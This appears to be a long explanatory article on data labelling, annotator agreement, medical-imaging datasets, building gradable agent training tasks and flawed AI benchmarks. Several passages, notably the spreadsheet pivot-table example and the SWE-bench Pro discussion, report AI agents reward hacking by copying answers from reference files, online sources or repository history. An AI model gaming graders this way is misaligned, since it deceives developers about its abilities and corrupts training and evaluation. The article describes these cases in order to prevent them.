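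Donhauser and colleagues also measured how well each group's labels worked as training data. Crowd workers, students, an expert and a language model (Google's Gemma 3) each labelled the same 1,000 sentences. The simpler task was to name the topic and sentiment, and the harder one also required marking the exact phrase. The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and scored them against the two experts' test labels. The table gives the F1 scores for a small Llama model. F1 penalises both missing and extra labels and reaches 100 for a perfect match.

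| Who labelled the training set | Agreement within the group, simpler task | Agreement within the group, harder task | Trained model's score, simpler task | Trained model's score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79 | 32 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63 | 51 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97 | 90 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| One expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Who did the labelling made little difference on the simpler task, but on the harder one a model trained on the expert's labels scored six points higher than one trained on the crowd's. Some of that lead may come from familiarity, since the expert had helped to curate the original version of the dataset. The "group" of language models was one model run five times, so its near-perfect agreement shows only that it gave nearly the same labels each time. The students agreed with one another far less, but their labels produced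 a better model than the language model's labels did on both tasks.

Gemma 3 was also a much weaker model than the ones at the top of Hartmann's ranking. Together, the two results suggest that a strong model can replace crowd workers at a far lower price where the guide is clear, but that an expert still has to produce the test labels and notice when the guide is wrong.

### Measuring agreement

When the correct answers aren't known, researchers usually judge labels by how often annotators agree. Percent agreement can make annotators look more reliable than they are when one answer is much more common than the others. In the Google team's random sample from EyePACS, pairs of doctors agreed on referral 95.9% of the time, but most of the photographs showed healthy eyes, which are easy to label. Among the referable photographs, average agreement was 77.7%, and all eight doctors agreed on only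 19.6% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which two annotators agree. The expected share, p_e, is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall proportion of each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

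Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs that the specialists had discussed. The table compares the ophthalmologists' majority grade with the specialists' consensus grade for 1,810 photographs.

| | Consensus: moderate or worse | Consensus: none or mild |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: moderate or worse | 176 | 31 |
| Majority: none or mild | 34 | 1,569 |

The two verdicts agree on 1,745 photographs, so p_o is 96.4%. The consensus puts 11.6% of photographs in the "moderate or worse" group and the majority puts 11.4% there. The expected agreement is therefore:

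p_e = 0.116 × 0.114 + 0.884 × 0.886 ≈ 0.796

κ = (0.964 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) ≈ 0.82

A grader who wrote "none" on every photograph would agree with the consensus 88.4% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

For scales with several grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The quadratic version squares the distance, so a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as one of a single grade. With all five grades, the ophthalmologists' majority has a weighted kappa of 0.87 against the consensus. The ordinary kappa for the same photographs is 0.65, because most disagreements were by a single grade. Two published kappas are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same weights. Kappa also depends on how common the disease was in each sample.

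### Settling disagreements

The cheapest way to settle a disagreement is a vote. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If they all mislabel the same photographs, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many people vote.

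Real annotators fall in between. Suppose dust on the lens looks like a bleed and misleads every annotator on 10% of the photographs, while mistakes on the rest are independent and each annotator is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote is then right 86.9% of the time with three annotators and 89.0% with five, and adding more cannot raise the accuracy above 90%.

A specialist reviewed 193 photographs where the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge that marks the earliest stage of the disease. Another 20% involved artefacts such as dust spots and lens marks, which tend to recur in many photographs from the same camera. In 16%, the disagreement was over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a bleed, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

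Voting helped the retina specialists. Working alone, they caught 74.6%, 74.4% and 82.1% of the photographs that the consensus later rated moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, close to the roughly 87% expected if their mistakes had been independent. The same three people set the consensus, which probably inflates all these figures. Voting also helped Hartmann's annotators, but less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent, partly because the contradictory guide led many of them to make the same mistake. Roughly ten people judged each comment, and those in the majority vote averaged about 70%. Even nine independent judges of that quality would have reached 90%, but his reached 86.2%.

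A simple vote also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability without an answer key. It begins with the majority vote as a provisional truth. From that it estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when the truth is "diseased" and when it is "healthy". It then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for every photograph, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. The new probabilities lead to new estimates of reliability, and the two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing. The second step uses this formula:

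P(truth = k | labels) ∝ p_k × Π_j π_j(k, l_j)

In this formula, p_k is the estimated share of photographs whose true answer is k, l_j is the answer annotator j gave, and π_j(k, l_j) is how often annotator j gives that answer when the true answer is k. The symbol Π means the terms for all the annotators are multiplied together.

Suppose half of the photographs show disease, and that annotator A is right 95% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time, on diseased and healthy eyes alike. A says "diseased" while B and C say "healthy". A majority vote would record "healthy". Dawid and Skene's method multiplies the probabilities of the three answers, which gives 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the eye is diseased and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is healthy. The probability of disease is therefore 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or 89%. If only a tenth of the photographs showed disease, it would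 be 48%.

The method needs many labels from each person, so it would give almost no information about the reliability of the doctor who graded 20 images. It also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If B and C both mistake dust for disease and A doesn't, the method may rate A as the unreliable one.

Discussion can correct a shared mistake if at least one participant sees it or a closer look reveals it. The three specialists changed the majority's grade for 113 of 1,813 photographs, raising it for 97 of them. They found 25 cases of moderate disease that the majority had missed, including 22 it had marked as completely healthy.

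Specialists' time is expensive, so Krause and colleagues used discussion sparingly. Their training set had more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades. The specialists discussed another 3,737, which the researchers used to choose settings such as image resolution. For moderate or worse disease, the new model's AUC, the probability that it scores a diseased photograph above a healthy one, was 0.986, against 0.942 for the 2016 design. Krause and colleagues credit the discussed grades with part of this improvement, but they also changed the network, the resolution and the amount of data, so the experiment can't show how large that part was.

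### Linking cases to later outcomes

Nobody on the Google project checked the grades against what later happened to the patients. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may do badly on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would overlook, because those signs would be missing from the labels too. To link a photograph to a later diagnosis, someone at the hospital has to keep a key that matches the anonymous code to the patient, get permission to use it, and wait for the diagnosis.

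Where a decisive test exists, it would be quicker. Optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in cross-section, shows macular swelling directly. Krause and colleagues call their reliance on exudates a key limitation and recommend also using these scans for future labels.

Later blindness is an unreliable label for diabetic retinopathy because treatment changes the outcome. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and that treatment greatly reduces the risk. Doctors treat the cases they find, so a dataset that labelled eyes by whether they later went blind would record many correctly detected cases as healthy.

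### Keeping the test data apart

Whoever splits the data has to keep all of a patient's photographs in the same set. Most patients contribute two eyes, which usually look alike. Gulshan and colleagues mention an earlier public competition whose winning program did about as well as an ophthalmologist who graded the wrong eye of the same patient. If one eye is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can score well partly by recognising the patient.

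The Google team tested its model on two separate collections of photographs, one from EyePACS clinics in 2015 and another taken at three French hospitals between 2005 and 2010. Seven or eight doctors, chosen for their consistency, graded each test photograph independently, and a tie counted as referable. Some of these doctors had also graded the training images, and Gulshan and colleagues say the model still needs testing against experts who had no part in building it.

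Extra gradings matter more in the data used to measure performance than in the data used for training. When the team trained new models with fewer gradings per photograph, performance barely changed. The team then kept one model fixed and reduced the gradings per photograph in the tuning set, which it used to measure performance, from an average of 4.5 to one, and the measured performance fell by 36%.

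Poor test labels can also hide a real improvement. Krause and colleagues gave their model sharper images and measured how well it detected mild or worse disease. The sharper images helped only slightly when the model was judged against the specialists' majority vote, but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was judged against the consensus after discussion. A team with only the majority vote might have decided that higher resolution wasn't worth the effort.

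Widely used benchmarks also contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined the test sets of ten popular collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples where a trained model confidently disagreed with the stored label, and crowd workers who checked them found that about half were real errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. On the mislabelled examples, smaller networks sometimes gave the correct answer more often than larger ones, perhaps because the larger ones had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. An error rate of a few per cent can reverse the ranking of two models whose scores differ by one point, though it matters little when they differ by 10.

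### Auditing and updating after release

Google's system went into 11 clinics in Thailand, a country with about 4.5 million diabetic patients and 200 retina specialists. Nurses there had been sending eye photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer. The system could in principle reply within ten minutes. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to read. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and a patient with a rejected image had to visit a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses. Their paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, attributes much of the difficulty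 to the model requiring better images than the clinics could provide.

The 2016 results contained a hint of this. The team calculated its main accuracy figures only on photographs that doctors considered gradable, which excluded 1,158 of the 9,946 in the EyePACS test. When the team included them and counted an unreadable photograph as a reason for referral, the model caught about as many cases as before, but the share of other patients it correctly cleared fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

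Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) use the term "data cascades" for problems like these, which begin in the data and grow until they surface much later. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States, most of whom worked in fields such as health and conservation, and 92% had experienced at least one cascade. The researchers blame incentives, since people earn publications and promotion for new models but get little credit for careful data collection and documentation. Interviews can't show how much damage the cascades did, but the Thai clinics fit the description. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* lists the lessons Google's team drew after screening more than 200,000 people, and the first is that the quality of data and labels matters as much as the quantity.

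The system did well on the photographs it accepted. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later Thai trial in which specialists who reviewed the photographs caught 84.8% of sight-threatening cases. Brant and colleagues give the system's figure as 91.4%.

Brant and colleagues, some of whom work for the companies behind the system, also audited its use in India, where it had screened more than 600,000 patients. About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 photographs at random and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. Among 4,537 photographs from 2019 to 2023, the system detected 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases. It graded the four it missed as moderate, so those patients still received a referral. The audit left out photographs on which the ophthalmologists couldn't agree, which were probably among the hardest to grade. The system still rejected 20.9%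 of images, while the ophthalmologists found 13.1% unreadable. For patients over 60, its rejection rate was 32.5%.

One system's good results are weak evidence of how well another will perform. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested several retinal systems in India and found that they caught from 59.7% to 97.7% of cases.

A dataset also goes out of date as clinics buy new cameras, different patients come for screening, and doctors revise their definitions. The 2017 dataset was an update of the 2016 one, with far more photographs from EyePACS. Regrading them all with US ophthalmologists would have been too expensive, so Krause and colleagues kept the grades that EyePACS's own staff had given. They trained the model to predict the screening graders' and ophthalmologists' grades separately, rather than treating them as the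 same label. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse, so someone has to test every new version on fresh cases. At the rate of the Indian audit, that takes at least 1,200 new gradings by ophthalmologists every quarter for as long as the system is in use.

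## Building tasks that a program can grade

The Google team needed only a grade for each retinal photograph. Office work and programming take many steps and can be done correctly in more than one way, so one stored answer is often not enough. Developers call a language model an agent when it does this work with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program. They build or buy tasks and environments to train agents by reinforcement learning.

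*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that software engineers usually build the environment, while specialists such as accountants, doctors and lawyers design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score attempts. Laboratories mostly hire these specialists through staffing firms, for at least three months. Barber and Denain add that a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often holds only one, because preparing another code repository costs little, and most mathematics problems need no environment at all.

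### A spreadsheet task from start to finish

Barber and Denain give the example of a task that asks an agent for a pivot table showing revenue by region. A pivot table is a summary that a spreadsheet program calculates from raw rows. The grader compares the agent's table with a reference solution.

The task writer begins by asking a sales analyst at a wholesale company how she prepares these figures. She exports the list of orders, leaves out the cancelled ones, subtracts returns and groups the rest by region. She also mentions complications an outsider wouldn't think of. Returns appear as negative rows, some orders appear twice because the company changed software, and the finance director wants revenue without sales tax.

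An engineer then sets up a spreadsheet program with a workbook of 4,000 invented orders that include all these complications. The agent gets commands for opening files, editing cells, inserting pivot tables and saving. The copy of the program has to behave like the real one. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI models to write copies of websites, and that these copies are buggy and useless for training.

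The writer drafts the instruction: "Make a pivot table of third-quarter revenue by region, without tax and net of returns, on a new sheet called Summary." The analyst does the task herself, and her totals become the reference solution. The grader is a short program that opens the saved workbook, finds the table on the Summary sheet and compares each region's total with the analyst's. The agent passes only if every total matches to the cent and the original rows haven't changed.

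A second analyst now solves the task from the instruction and the workbook, without seeing the reference solution. Her total for the northern region is $9,600 lower. The first analyst had included an order that a customer placed on 30 September, while the second left it out because the company sent the invoice on 2 October. Counting by order date and counting by invoice date are both normal practice, so the writer adds "by order date" to the instruction. If the first analyst had made a mistake, the writer would have corrected the reference solution instead.

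The developer then runs a model on the task 64 times and reads the attempts, five of which pass. The grader rejected several attempts that had the right totals because the sheet was called "summary" with a small "s", so the writer loosens that check. More seriously, in two of the passing attempts the agent copied the totals from the reference solution, which the engineer had left in a folder the agent could open. Training on this task would have reinforced searching for answer files, a clear case of reward hacking.

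The engineer moves the reference solution out of the environment and makes the grader check that the summary is a working pivot table, so that typing in the totals isn't enough. The developer then runs the model again, since the changed check may accept bad work or reject good work.

### What buyers and builders worry about

Barber and Denain spoke to nine of their 18 sources and received written answers from the other nine. Four more people checked the findings without adding to them. The article quotes its sources anonymously and seldom gives the number who held a view. Some sources also sell tasks and benefit if customers believe that good ones are hard to make, so the interviews can't show how often problems occur.

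Interviewees mentioned resistance to reward hacking more consistently than any other quality. One researcher called it "the minimum" and gave two examples of reward hacking: an agent looks up the solution online, or it opens later versions of the code that already contain the fix. A founder said that preventing such tricks takes "many many iterations". Preventing them remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

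Interviewees also wanted tasks of varied difficulty that draw on common skills, so that what a model learns on one helps with the next. A further problem with coding tasks is that many programs can pass the same tests and get the same score, even though some are much better designed than others.

The main bottleneck was producing more tasks without letting quality fall. One founder said finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Another said this was the only thing stopping the company from earning more. Buyers also worry that contractors will use a language model to write the tasks, as many Mechanical Turk workers did with their jobs. A model may then be trained on accounting tasks that contain another model's mistakes.

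### Setting the difficulty

A group of attempts that all pass or all fail teaches the model nothing about what works, so a task has to suit the model's current ability. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts. The chance that they all succeed is p^G, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is therefore:

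P(usable contrast) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With a success rate of 2% and 64 attempts, this is about 73%. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 92% |

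Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This is because, below that level, most of the computing time goes into groups of attempts that all fail, as the table shows.

A usable contrast between passing and failing attempts can still depend on only one or two passes. At a success rate of 2%, 64 attempts produce 1.3 successes on average. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 1/64, so the passing attempt is 63/64 above it and each of the others is 1/64 below. Training then strongly reinforces whatever the passing attempt did, even if it cheated. If a model solves a task properly in 2% of attempts and fools the grader in another 1%, a third of the attempts that training reinforces are hacks.

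When no attempt succeeds, the developer can't tell whether the task is hard, impossible or wrongly graded. A task with a true success rate of 2% has about an 8% chance of producing no successes in 128 attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that a success rate of zero is acceptable only if a second person has solved the task blind. Such tasks can be worth keeping, because the model may be able to learn from them after training on easier ones. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

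A laboratory might drop a task when the model solves it about 70% of the time, probably because the model has little left to learn from it and harder tasks make better use of the computing time. The cut-off doesn't follow from the formula, since 64 attempts at a 70% success rate will almost certainly include both passes and failures. Unlike a biopsy result, which stays true however good models become, a training task loses its value once models can do it reliably, so suppliers have to keep writing new ones.

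### Grading open-ended work

A program can compare revenue totals, but a reply to a worried patient has no single correct text to compare it with. OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, therefore uses rubrics to grade replies. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each rubric entry contains a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a record of whether the model's answer met the criterion.

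Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight since breakfast and that the ache has spread to his jaw. The rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for telling him to rest until it comes, and subtract 8 for suggesting that he wait for an appointment. An answer that recommends an ambulance, doesn't mention rest, and adds that seeing his doctor next week would also be fine earns 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. Without the penalty, a model could score well by including every possible piece of advice.

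*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) shows how much writing this takes. The researchers submitted HealthBench questions to Google and graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. The matching rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary and a range of 2 to 48. About 85% of the criteria each had to be written for a single conversation. The rest were "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations. About 30% of all criteria described things an answer should avoid. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged each criterion in a separate request.

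GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Kourabi and Patel report that it has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in sectors that each make up more than 5% of the economy. OpenAI worked with experts who had an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks include preparing a tax return for an invented client, making slides for a resort and cutting commercials from stock footage, and many would take a person several hours. The model gets an instruction and supporting documents, as an employee would.

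GDPval's graders are experts who compare the model's work with another expert's and choose the better one. This lets them consider qualities nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as whether the slides look professional. But an expert has to do each task first to provide the comparison, and graders have to judge the results again for every new model. OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive". Expert comparison would be far too slow for reinforcement learning, in which a model may make 64 attempts at each of thousands of tasks. Kourabi and Patel also think GDPval leans towards unusually specific digital work.

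### Judging models and doctors

A rubric works at scale only if a model can apply it about as well as an expert. To check this, OpenAI had doctors grade answers against 34 of HealthBench's consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors. They cover 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion, most of them graded by two doctors.

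GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the doctors. The doctors marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, but a judge that always did so would score only about 0.44, because macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". On HealthBench's own measure, agreement between GPT-4.1 and the doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, the same as agreement between doctors.

Matching the doctors is a modest standard here, because the doctors disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. Two doctors who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases, so the real agreement corresponds to a kappa of slightly under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas found that a few harsh or lenient doctors caused little of the disagreement. Differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement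 rate. The criterion explained another 15.8%. Most of the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the text predicted it well.

Task writers can at least partly control one cause of disagreement. When a conversation lacked necessary information or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty. True medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because doctors agree on how to answer when the evidence is unclear. Better writing would help only a little, though, since the effect explained about 3% of the variation.

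Borgohain and Mariathas also cite research in which pathologists reached the accepted diagnosis for only 75.3% of breast biopsies, and for 48% of those with borderline abnormal cells. So even the biopsy result used as the outcome label for a mammogram is partly a matter of judgement. Random disagreement matters less for training than a consistent error. If the judge slightly overrates long or confident answers, training will make the model's answers longer and more confident, and testing the judge on a fixed set of answers may not show how far this can go.

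### Tests that reject correct code

Laboratories keep their training tasks private, so public evidence about faulty graders comes mainly from benchmarks. The best-studied benchmarks test coding, and their makers take tasks from the public history of software projects, where a programmer has already reported a bug, fixed it and written tests for the fix. Kourabi and Patel report that one such collection, SWE-rebench, began with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336, fewer than 5%. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and passed afterwards, and the fix broke no test that had passed before.

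These checks show that the original fix passes, but a different correct fix might still fail. SWE-bench, a similar benchmark from 2023, was already known to have this problem. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

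In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the instruction. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read type information from Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, the name that the original programmer had chosen, so a correct solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked additional functionality that the instruction didn't include. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs together, but the instruction described only one, so models that fixed only that bug failed the tests for the other two.

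About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved only the sound tasks would score about 84%, so the slow progress near 80% was weak evidence about the limits of the models. Some models passed flawed tasks anyway, probably because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was missing from the instruction, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also tested whether three models remembered the tasks, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

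OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that one too. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the July 2026 audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

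The faults included the same overly strict tests and vague instructions, as well as instructions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests were too weak and passed incomplete work. The engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. Developers often notice an overly strict test because good models keep failing it, but they have less reason to check a weak test that models pass.

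A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it was at least 105. The audit doesn't show how many of these passes came from weak tests, memory or lucky guesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Barber and Denain's researcher had warned about this trick. The fault is in the data, because whoever prepared the task left the solution where the model could find it.

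### Wrong answer keys in mathematics and science

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has much simpler graders. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, and the grader compares that answer with a stored one. The comparison is reliable, but the stored answer may be wrong. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems. Epoch AI initially reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

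That estimate turned out to be far too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a notice from May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some of the corrections may have been minor, but the gap between 42% and one in 20 is so large that the earlier reviewers evidently missed most of the mistakes.

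The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam is about what should count as a mistake. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI collected the exam's 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers wanted questions that AI couldn't answer, so contributors tried each one on several leading models. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. Because the subjects were specialised, the organisers didn't expect the reviewers to verify each solution in full.

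This procedure tends to collect questions whose stored answers are wrong, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions, and 3% of them had wrong answers that no model matched. All 2,100 would have passed the filter, making up 16% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. Contributors could therefore be careful nearly all the time and still produce a collection with many errors. The same thing happens when a laboratory selects training tasks that its model never solves.

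In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used its own software and outside experts to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers to 321 text-only questions and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder reports that 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

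The organisers replied with their own review, in which experts disputed about 18% of answers in biology, chemistry and health. They argue that one dissenting reviewer shouldn't be enough to reject a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't. Some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, which a literature search might not find, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. When the organisers counted every question with a single dissenter, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's.

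Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer is rejected. Requiring several reviewers and hearing the author's defence seems fairer, but it still left nearly one in five answers in dispute. The organisers estimate that 15.4% of answers across the whole exam are disputed, based on two rounds in which students from leading American universities fully solved samples of 200 questions. A model that scored much above 85% would have to match some answers that experts reject.

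In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. They set a high standard and put doubtful cases in the last group, so these numbers don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher where the original question or answer was faulty. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the researchers used models' answers to find errors and suggest repairs. This could have moved the answer key towards mistakes that models share, although human experts made the final decisions.

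### Checking at the limit of expert knowledge

All these benchmarks had expert reviewers, and hundreds of errors still got through. One reason is that confirming an answer independently takes about as long as solving the problem. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Reading the author's solution is quicker, but the reviewer can easily accept a false step in it.

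Qualified reviewers also become scarce. Thousands of doctors can grade a retina, but only a few people may be able to judge a question based on a contributor's own experiments. With so few reviewers, a vote can't do much to correct individual mistakes. Zhai and colleagues set questions aside when experts couldn't resolve their disagreements, when the answer depended on unusual assumptions, or when checking it required expertise they didn't have.

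AI models can do part of this work. They contributed to the FrontierMath review that found far more errors than the earlier human review, and OpenAI says they have also made flaws in coding tasks easier to detect. But someone still has to check a model's objections, and in the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents and researcher caught fewer of the weak tests than the engineers did. A developer who relies on a model to verify tasks too hard for human experts cannot independently measure how often the model is wrong.

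*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. The systems had to produce full solutions instead of short answers, so experts wrote referee reports on them, as they would for a journal. Scientific American reports that the organisers paid the graders and brought them together at Harvard for two days. One participant described the grading as "kind of a painful, thankless task". Wei's argument depends on instant, repeatable checks, and this grading was far slower and harder to repeat.

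Problems that nobody has solved have no stored answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a computer can often verify only one side of a mathematical statement. If someone claims that no object with certain properties exists, a program can quickly confirm a counterexample, but it can't confirm the claim by failing to find one. Confirming the claim requires a proof, which experts have to read unless someone writes it in a formal language for a proof checker. Biology has no equivalent of a proof checker, and settling a disputed answer may require running the experiment.

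## How many examples are enough

No fixed number of examples is enough for every domain. Some models need millions, while others improve sharply after training on a single example. Much of the difference comes from what the model has already learned and how rare the important cases are.

### The learning curve

To find out whether more data would help, researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples of a dataset and score each version on the same test set. A graph of the results is a learning curve, and over much of its length it usually follows a simple formula:

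error = a · n^(−β)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β (beta) determines how steeply the error falls as n grows. The constant a sets the height of the whole curve, so a design with a lower a makes fewer errors at every size of dataset. If the dataset grows by a factor of m, the error shrinks by a factor of m^β. Halving the error therefore takes:

m = 2^(1/β)

If a model's error is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of labelled examples, halving the error takes 4 times the data when β is 0.5, about 7 times when it is 0.35, and 1,024 times when it is 0.1. A hospital with 10,000 labelled scans would need 40,000 in total to halve its model's error at β = 0.5, but more than 10 million at β = 0.1.

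Mathematical theory typically predicts an exponent of 0.5 or 1 (Hutter, 2021, *Learning Curve Theory*). The exponents for real datasets turned out to be smaller. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves at the Chinese company Baidu, using the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics processor. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formula. For the two language models, "error" means the loss in predicting text.

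| Task | β | Data needed to cut error by a tenth | Data needed to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4.9 times | About 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 3.1 times | About 1,600 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 2.3 times | About 225 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| ImageNet, best single guess | 0.309 | 1.4 times | 9 times |
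| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 1.2 times | 4 times |

The two ImageNet rows show that the exponent depends on which score is used as well as on the task. Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. ImageNet's winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7% between 2012 and 2014. By their top-5 exponent, achieving that with more data alone would have taken about six times as many labelled images, but the entrants did it with the same images.

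Later measurements make the language figures look less bleak. No model can predict text perfectly, because a writer could often have chosen any of several words, so researchers added a floor, c, to the formula:

error = c + a · n^(−β)

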